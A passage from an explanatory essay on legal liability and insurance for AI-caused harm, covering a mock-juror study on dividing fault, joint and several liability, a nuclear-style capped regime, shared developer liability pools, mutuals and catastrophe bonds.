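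The same method can apply to containing a single accident. Gudmundsson and colleagues give the example of an apartment fire, where the steps are to keep the fire from other buildings, keep it from other apartments, and put it out. An AI fault that spreads from one customer to many, and then to the payment system, has similar stages.

A court is unlikely to make a blameless deployer pay $6.8 million because it might have failed on another day. But firms could agree to such terms in advance, so the model is more useful for drafting contracts than for deciding cases. It also assumes that everyone can pay and that all the firms know the possible losses and how well precautions work. Those assumptions are hard to meet when nobody knows where a threshold lies.

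### Where jurors put the blame

Under any rule based on shares of fault, a jury has to decide those shares. The mock-juror experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, published in November 2026, tested how people divide fault when an AI system is involved. Each of the 199 participants judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data.

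Participants in the experiment first divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. They then learned that an AI system can't legally be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, they learned a set of legal rules and divided the fault once more, while a calculator showed how much each party would pay.

36% of respondents blamed the AI system in at least one case. In 71 of the 97 judgments (73%) where they had to reassign that blame, they assigned at least some of it to someone other than the company that deployed the system. That figure overstates the shift, because someone who scales up everyone else's share proportionally also gives some to the victim and user. Allowing for this, blame moved disproportionately to the victim or user in 27% of the judgments.

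One participant assigned 10% of the fault for the leaked manuscript to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. With the AI system off the list, the shares became 25% for the victim, 30% for the deployer and 45% for the user. The deployer's share fell even though the AI system was its own product. Suppose the loss is $100,000 and the user has no money.

| How the AI system's 15% moves | Victim collects, proportionate liability | Victim collects, joint and several liability |
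|---|---|---|
| All to the deployer | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| As this participant moved it | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Joint and several liability protects the victim when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts to the victim. A court could prevent both shifts by treating the AI system like an employee. When an employee injures someone while working, the law adds the employee's share of fault to the employer's. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, the jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The combined 64% put the employer above the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability.

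That threshold is a liability cliff. Nguyen and colleagues used four cliffs to test whether jurors would adjust their findings to help the victim once they knew the rule. The last column gives the estimated change in the proportion of findings on the side of the cliff that favors the victim, with the 95% confidence interval.

| Rule | Effect of the cliff on a $100,000 loss | Change, in percentage points |
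|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | A victim 1% at fault receives nothing | 2.2 (−2.3 to 6.6) |
| 50% bar | A victim receives $51,000 at 49% fault and nothing at 50% | 4.7 (−3.0 to 12.5) |
| Joint and several liability | A deployer 1% at fault may owe the victim's full damages | 0.6 (−6.4 to 7.5) |
| 51% threshold | A deployer owes $50,000 at 50% fault and up to $100,000 at 51% | 6.8 (−1.3 to 14.9) |

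Jurors rarely changed sides, doing so in 10 of 258 judgments after learning about a cliff and in 3 of 131 in the group that learned only rules without a cliff. Together, the four rules moved findings towards the victim by an average of 3.9 points, a narrowly statistically significant shift.

The jurors who moved a share of fault across the threshold never mentioned the money. One reduced the victim's share from 50% to 49% and called it "a small adjustment". Another raised the deployer's from 10% to exactly 51%, after assuming that the deployer had promised to keep the manuscript safe. The case description mentioned no such promise. If real jurors reason like this, a judge reading their explanations could not tell that the rule had influenced them.

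### Joint liability for AI harm

Nguyen and colleagues propose that joint and several liability should apply when two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and unintentionally cause an indivisible harm. They argue that jurors would be unlikely to blame innocent deployers just to make a company with money pay. The most relevant evidence is a small group of 58 judgments in which participants had found the deployer blameless before learning about joint and several liability. Only two of those findings changed after they learned about it.

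This is encouraging but limited. Participants didn't know whether the user could pay, so they had little reason to think the victim needed the deployer's money. Jurors in a real trial may guess whether the user can pay. Participants also worked alone, without lawyers' arguments or jury deliberation, on short written cases with one victim each. For some rules, few participants started near the cliff. For contributory negligence, only 23% of the relevant judgments began in the range the researchers had chosen for testing it. The confidence intervals are wide enough to include effects that would matter in practice. An earlier study of real verdicts, by Eli Best and John Donohue, found that juries were less likely to put a victim above 50% fault where doing so would bar recovery, but it compared states with different rules, so other differences between the states could explain the result.

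The proposal has precedents. Nevada and Oregon generally use proportionate liability but make exceptions for hazardous substances, and the EU's new product liability rules make companies jointly and severally liable when they are responsible for the same damage. By contrast, Colorado's 2026 law divides liability for discrimination claims involving automated decisions between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

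Nguyen and colleagues accept that their rule could slow down smaller AI companies. That tradeoff seems reasonable for a $100,000 loss, since the rule makes sure the victim is paid. But in the $51.2 billion payment failure, a deployer with $5 million that was 1% at fault could never pay the bill, and the domino effect would leave it little reason to reduce its part of the damage. A legislature could limit such a firm to its own share and keep joint and several liability for developers and large deployers, which can pay more and do more to prevent the jump. It should define a large deployer by its assets or revenue, not by its percentage of fault, so that who owes $25 billion does not depend on whether a jury chooses 50% or 51%.

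## Can insurance, caps and shared funds cover the largest losses?

Insurance and shared funds could cover an AI failure that costs tens of billions of dollars, and perhaps $100 billion if the largest developers had to pay for one another's accidents. They could not cover a $1 trillion loss. Only a government could pay most of that, and capping liability means deciding in advance that the developer won't. Insurance makes developers safer only if the insurer monitors them closely and charges the careless ones more.

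### Why threshold losses are hard to insure

Insurers usually set premiums from past claims, but these can be badly misleading when harm has a threshold. The payment-system fault described earlier has a 10% chance of occurring. An insurer that had only seen such faults hit 500 firms would expect claims of $50 million, when the true expected figure is $2.6 billion.

Old claims are even less useful when the technology changes quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, the oldest claims in a three-year record date from when agents could complete only tasks 1/512 as long as today's.

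Insurers also rely on claims arriving at different times, as they usually do for house fires. This lets them promise far more cover than they could pay out at once. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) very roughly estimates that American property and casualty insurers have promised $30 trillion to $45 trillion of cover. They have about $1.1 trillion of surplus, the money left after setting aside what they expect to owe. A flaw in a popular AI model could bring thousands of claims on the same day, and an insurer needs far larger reserves for losses correlated in this way.

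A single AI catastrophe could also be too big for the whole industry. A $1 trillion loss would use up nearly all of American insurers' surplus and leave almost nothing for hurricanes and car crashes. In practice, insurers offer much less cover than that. Trout finds that the largest policies are for a few billion dollars, and that a company buying several could get at most $20 billion of cover.

### Insurers are pulling back

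Ordinary business policies have covered many AI losses because nothing in them mentioned AI. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line, which could approve a whole faulty batch before anybody noticed, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, form CG4047, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Lyons expects disputes about what that phrase includes. If an employee asks a chatbot for advice and then injures a customer, it isn't obvious whether the injury arose out of AI.

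Some brokers want narrower exclusions. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers make money by arranging cover, so they have a reason to want more of it. Doyle also said there had been very few claims so far. The small number of claims is reassuring about everyday errors but weak evidence about threshold harm.

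The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) in September. Allen proposes four policy interventions to build a strong AI insurance market. Allen's main concern is that businesses will adopt AI more slowly if they can't insure it.

For catastrophes, older exclusions matter more than the new ones. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout and colleagues want insurers to cover much more AI risk, but even they advise insurers to exclude losses from a failure at an upstream model provider for now. If a fault at an AI provider stopped the payment system and a shop lost a week's sales, the shop would therefore probably have no cover.

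An insurance exclusion can reduce what victims recover, even though it does not change who is liable. Suppose a small company's AI agent does $10 million of damage and the company has $2 million. The victims would recover everything if the company had a $10 million policy that covered the damage, but only $2 million if the policy excluded it.

Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October 2026. According to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), the filing warns that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that insurers may lack the expertise to cover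 such an incident.

Companies tend to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, because investors may sue over an omission. The warning is therefore weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but it is consistent with Trout's figures on how much insurers can cover. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a much smaller loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The filing also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses, however large.

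### How nuclear power pays for an accident

American lawmakers faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Their solution, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, limited what reactor owners could owe and required them to insure up to a set amount. It now works in three steps, with amounts that have applied since 2024:

1. Each plant's owner buys $500 million of liability insurance per site. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, provides it.
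2. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor owner in the country pays a share of the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, this adds roughly $15 billion.
3. Beyond the combined total of about $15.5 billion, the owners owe nothing more. Congress would have to decide whether taxpayers should compensate the remaining victims.

A $10 billion accident would therefore cost the insurers $500 million and the owners $100 million per reactor, and victims would recover all their losses. After a $100 billion accident, victims or taxpayers would bear $84.5 billion of the losses.

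Congress added the second step in 1975. It gave every owner a financial reason to care how the others ran their plants, but the owners created a strong body to police themselves, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The institute has real power. When one owner ignored its warnings, it shared them with the owner's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

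Trout infers from the delay that companies may not cooperate because of a bill that arrives only after a disaster, but might because of annual premiums. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators began paying premiums to their own mutual insurer, which requires its members to belong to the institute. But the accident had also frightened the whole industry, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the premiums.

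### A capped regime for AI

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes a version of the nuclear system for frontier AI. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Lawmakers might define these events by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure or threat, or what was hit, such as critical infrastructure.

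The developer's liability for such an event would be strict, exclusive and limited. Strict means that the developer pays however careful it was, though it could still argue that a claimant wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit their own losses. Exclusive means that victims can claim only from the developer, not from the companies that deployed the model or the people who used it. This reduces litigation, and insurers don't face the risk that one event will trigger dozens of policies. Limited means that the law caps the developer's total liability, and developers must carry insurance for it.

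Under the exclusive liability Trout proposes, a bank that relied on one AI provider and had no backup would owe nothing to the people its failure hurt, so it would have less reason to pay for a backup. Trout accepts this drawback, arguing that developers can usually reduce the risk more cheaply than deployers can, and increasingly so as AI systems act more independently. That argument is convincing for a flaw inside a model, but less so for a threshold that depends on how many banks use the same model.

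In a reply to van der Merwe and colleagues, Weil objects more broadly to the nuclear model. The public bears any harm above the cap, so the developer has no financial reason to prevent it. Weil thinks this may be tolerable for nuclear power because regulators know how to make a reactor safe. Nobody knows how to do that for arbitrarily capable AI, so he wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the largest losses. In his view, the nuclear model makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims.

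Trout replies that insolvency caps liability anyway. If a developer had $20 billion in assets, the law could cap its liability at $60 billion and require it to insure for the full amount. Victims could then collect three times as much as they could from its assets alone, and the developer's premiums would reflect the larger sum.

This answer works only if the cap is higher than what the developer could pay. A $60 billion cap would protect a developer that has $131 billion from more than half of what it could lose. Trout says the cap should be well above developers' assets, but suggests that raising it far beyond $200 billion would reduce AI activity without increasing care. Less activity is not necessarily a drawback, because a developer may be right to cut back if harm grows faster than use.

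If a developer sought $200 billion of insurance, commercial insurers could provide about a tenth of it, by Trout's later estimate. The rest would have to come from other developers, investors outside the insurance industry or the government.

### Could developers pay $20 billion?

In the 2025 paper, Trout asks whether frontier developers could pay an unexpected bill of about $20 billion. Trout chose this sum because insurers could cover all or most of it, not as an estimate of what a catastrophe would cost.

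In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so any of them could have paid for a disaster its AI caused. Smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably have gone bankrupt. Anthropic and OpenAI might have survived by raising more money, but investors might have been reluctant to fund a company that had just caused a disaster.

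Anthropic's financial position has changed a great deal since then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the prospectus that the company had $131 billion on hand in October 2026. A $20 billion bill would take about 15% of that. Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, so not all of the money is spare.

Trout concluded, with some surprise, that the judgment-proof problem is not the main reason to want insurance for large developers, though the 2024 paper had listed it first. That conclusion applies only to losses of around $20 billion. A developer with $131 billion could pay for such a loss six times over, but could pay only 13% of a $1 trillion loss. Insurance is therefore available mainly for losses the richest developers could pay themselves, with little on offer for larger ones.

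### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a frontier AI company caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, every other frontier company would have to help pay the rest. American states already do something similar with insurance companies. When one becomes insolvent, a guaranty fund collects money from the others to pay its customers.

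The simplest trigger is that the responsible company has run out of money. Friedman also considers a fixed sum, a percentage of what the company can pay, or a decision by a public authority. These would let the others step in before the company failed. That might be sensible if its staff and models might end up with someone less scrupulous, or if it were about to make a major safety breakthrough, though almost any developer facing bankruptcy could claim that it was.

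Each company's share would depend on how risky it is. Friedman suggests estimating this from the computing power it uses, the number of parameters in its models (the values adjusted during training) and its revenue from AI. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which guarantees Americans' bank deposits, uses broadly similar formulas to charge banks. But all three measures mostly track a developer's size. A developer could spend $500 million on better testing without changing any of them, so the formula would also need to include audit results or something similar.

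The plan's main attraction is that it gives developers a reason to monitor one another, since each may have to pay for a rival's mistake. They might agree on common safety practices, pay for outside audits or give away tools for detecting dangerous behaviour. At present, a company that develops such a tool bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to others. Friedman would add an explicit exemption from antitrust law, so that developers could cooperate on safety without being treated as a cartel.

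One objection is moral hazard, the tendency to be less careful when someone else will pay. Friedman answers that if the others pay only after the responsible company has lost everything, that company has as much to lose as it does today. The remaining cost would fall on competitors, who understand the technology and can put pressure on a reckless company, rather than on victims, who could do nothing to prevent the accident.

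This is a good answer if the others pay only when the responsible company is insolvent. If they have to pay earlier, that company loses less than it would under ordinary liability. Under Friedman's proposal, their payments would then be treated as loans that the company must repay, and it could be denied government grants and legal protections.

The history of nuclear power is a reason for caution about peer monitoring. Friedman's pool, like the 1975 nuclear rule, would collect money only after an accident, so it might be just as slow to change behaviour. AI developers also compete for customers much more fiercely than nuclear operators do, so they have more reason to hide problems from each other.

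The pool's money is limited too. A $1 trillion catastrophe could bankrupt the careful developers along with the careless one. As Friedman acknowledges, the pool also pays only what a court has held the responsible company liable for. If a payment system stopped and courts refused to award damages for the pure economic loss, the other developers would owe nothing for it.

### Who pays for a $100 billion loss?

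Suppose there are five frontier developers, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a $100 billion loss. One has $20 billion, and the other four can pay whatever they owe.

In the capped regime, the developer must buy $20 billion of insurance. If the loss is larger, all five developers pay up to $8 billion each toward the rest, which caps total liability at $60 billion. In the residual pool, the developer has no insurance, and the other four split whatever it can't pay.

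| Who pays | No insurance | Capped regime | Residual pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible developer | $20 billion | $8 billion | $20 billion |
| Its insurer | $0 | $20 billion | $0 |
| The other four developers | $0 | $32 billion | $80 billion |
| Victims or taxpayers | $80 billion | $40 billion | $0 |

The pool is best for victims, as long as the other developers can each pay $20 billion. The capped regime halves the uncompensated loss but lets the responsible developer keep $12 billion it would otherwise have lost.

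Suppose a precaution would cut the chance of the catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, saving society an average of $500 million a year. The next table shows how much of that each party would save, ignoring insurers' costs and profits.

| Regime | Responsible developer saves | Each of the other four saves | All five developers save |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |
| Capped, insurer notices the precaution | $140 million | $40 million | $300 million |
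| Capped, insurer doesn't notice | $40 million | $40 million | $200 million |
| Residual pool | $100 million | $100 million | $500 million |

If the insurer cuts the premium when the developer takes the precaution, the developer saves more by taking it than it would without insurance. If the insurer charges the same premium either way, the developer saves less than half as much as it would without insurance. A badly run insurance requirement could therefore compensate victims better but make accidents more likely.

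If the precaution costs $360 million a year, the responsible developer won't buy it alone under any of these rules. In the pool, though, the other four could each contribute $65 million and still come out $35 million ahead, while the responsible developer would pay the remaining $100 million and break even. No such deal is possible in the capped regime, because all five together would save only $300 million. Even in the pool, the deal may still fail, because each of the four would like the others to contribute instead.

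The incentive to take precautions that keep harm below a threshold depends even more on the rules. Suppose an emergency shutdown would reduce the loss from $100 billion to $50 billion without making it any less likely, saving society $500 million a year. Without insurance, the judgment-proof developer would save nothing. In the capped regime, each of the five developers would save $20 million. In the pool, the responsible developer would again save nothing, while its four competitors would save $125 million each and so have the most reason to want the shutdown.

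### Mutuals, catastrophe bonds and the state

A mutual is an insurance company that its customers own. If every frontier developer belonged to the same mutual, they would elect its board, set its safety rules and pay for its inspectors. A careless member would raise everyone's premiums, so the others would have a reason to object every year, not only after a disaster. This could remedy the main weakness of Friedman's pool. He expects developers to form mutuals to insure themselves against liability.

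A mutual for AI developers would be better at disciplining its members than at spreading their risk. Five developers could split the cost of a catastrophe only five ways, whereas a car insurer can spread the cost of one driver's crash across a million customers. The mutual would also take 12 years to collect $60 billion if each developer paid in $1 billion a year, and a catastrophe could happen long before then.

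Trout and colleagues list catastrophe bonds as another possible source of money. An investor might pay $1 billion for a bond and receive interest above the normal rate. If a specified disaster happens before the bond matures, the investor loses some or all of the $1 billion, which goes towards paying for the damage. Insurers already use such bonds to raise money from outside the insurance industry for hurricanes and earthquakes.

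The bond contract could use a trigger that is easy to check, such as a national payment system being down for 24 hours. The money would then arrive quickly, without a long argument about fault. But a simple trigger can miss large losses. If payments failed repeatedly for 20 hours at a time, the bond would pay nothing, even though the damage could be enormous.

AI catastrophe bonds may also be harder to sell than hurricane bonds. Investors like hurricane bonds partly because a storm in Florida has little effect on their other investments. An AI failure that shut down payment systems or caused a financial panic could make the bond worthless just as their shares collapsed, so investors would demand much more interest. Even a small issue might be useful, though, because its price would show what people with money at stake thought of the risk.

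When losses exceed what private money can cover, the state becomes the insurer of last resort, whether or not it has agreed to. After a large enough disaster, a government will probably rescue victims, and perhaps an industry it considers vital to national security. Developers that expect a rescue have less reason to be careful, and they get this protection free. Trout suggests that the government charge for it, with higher premiums for riskier developers. The premiums would work much like a tax on dangerous activity, and the government could spend the money on safety.

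Charging developers for extinction risk could be useful even though no insurer could pay out afterward. But the premium would be hard to set because plausible estimates of the expected loss run from $20 million to $200 billion, as in the earlier table. Depending on which estimate a government used, the premium could be very low or high enough to bankrupt every developer.

Carpenter (2026) argues in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that insurers and the government can at least start practising for the largest losses. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. It would force somebody to work out which policies would have to pay if a major AI provider failed, and how much they would pay, though it wouldn't produce reliable probabilities.

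### When does insurance make developers safer?

Insurance makes a developer safer only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the developer's temptation to be less careful. Trout gives examples of both effects. One study found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful, but car insurers have also paid for a research institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. Research on environmental damage, including Judson Boomhower's work on oil and gas drilling, suggests that compulsory insurance can improve safety when small companies could otherwise avoid paying for damage by going bankrupt.

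Trout expects insurance to do the most good for rare catastrophes that harm outsiders. Customers can punish a company for a bad product by going elsewhere, but outsiders can't. Managers also tend to neglect disasters that will probably happen after they have left. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, a chief executive who stays for five years has a 95% chance of leaving before it happens. With insurance, the company would pay a premium for that risk in each of those five years.

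An insurer that could lose several billion dollars on one event also has to study how the disaster might happen and inspect its customers before it pays a claim, rather than learn from experience. Clear, strict liability helps as well. It makes developers pay for harm even if they were careful, so a careless developer gains less from hiring a lawyer who can make it look careful.

These conditions mostly don't hold for AI today. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. But in another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Insurers that misjudge their customers this badly will spread losses but do little to prevent them.

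Trout therefore opposes a broad requirement that would let developers buy small policies for routine accidents. Trout prefers a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, that covers a few major developers for the catastrophes other policies exclude. Under this proposal, developers could not meet the insurance requirement with a pure captive, an insurance company that a business sets up to insure only itself. A captive's money comes from the business that might cause the loss, so no outsider has a reason to check the developer's safety.

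Trout's employer sells AI insurance but did not fund this research. Some of the argument rests on intuition. To show that inability to pay is not the main problem, Trout asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and guesses that they wouldn't. That may be right, but it also gives reason to doubt that a premium would change their minds. Insuring against a 1% annual chance of a $20 billion claim would cost about $200 million a year, which is very little to a company with $131 billion. The insurer's power to stop a release by refusing cover would probably matter more than the price.

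Even a watchful insurer could miss a threshold that nobody has thought of. Trout's case studies suggest that insurers can price known dangers that are hard to measure, but struggle with dangers nobody has identified. Insurance also doesn't restrain a criminal who uses an AI model to attack a power grid. It can give the developer a reason to make the model harder to misuse, but only if the developer is liable for the attack and the policy covers it.
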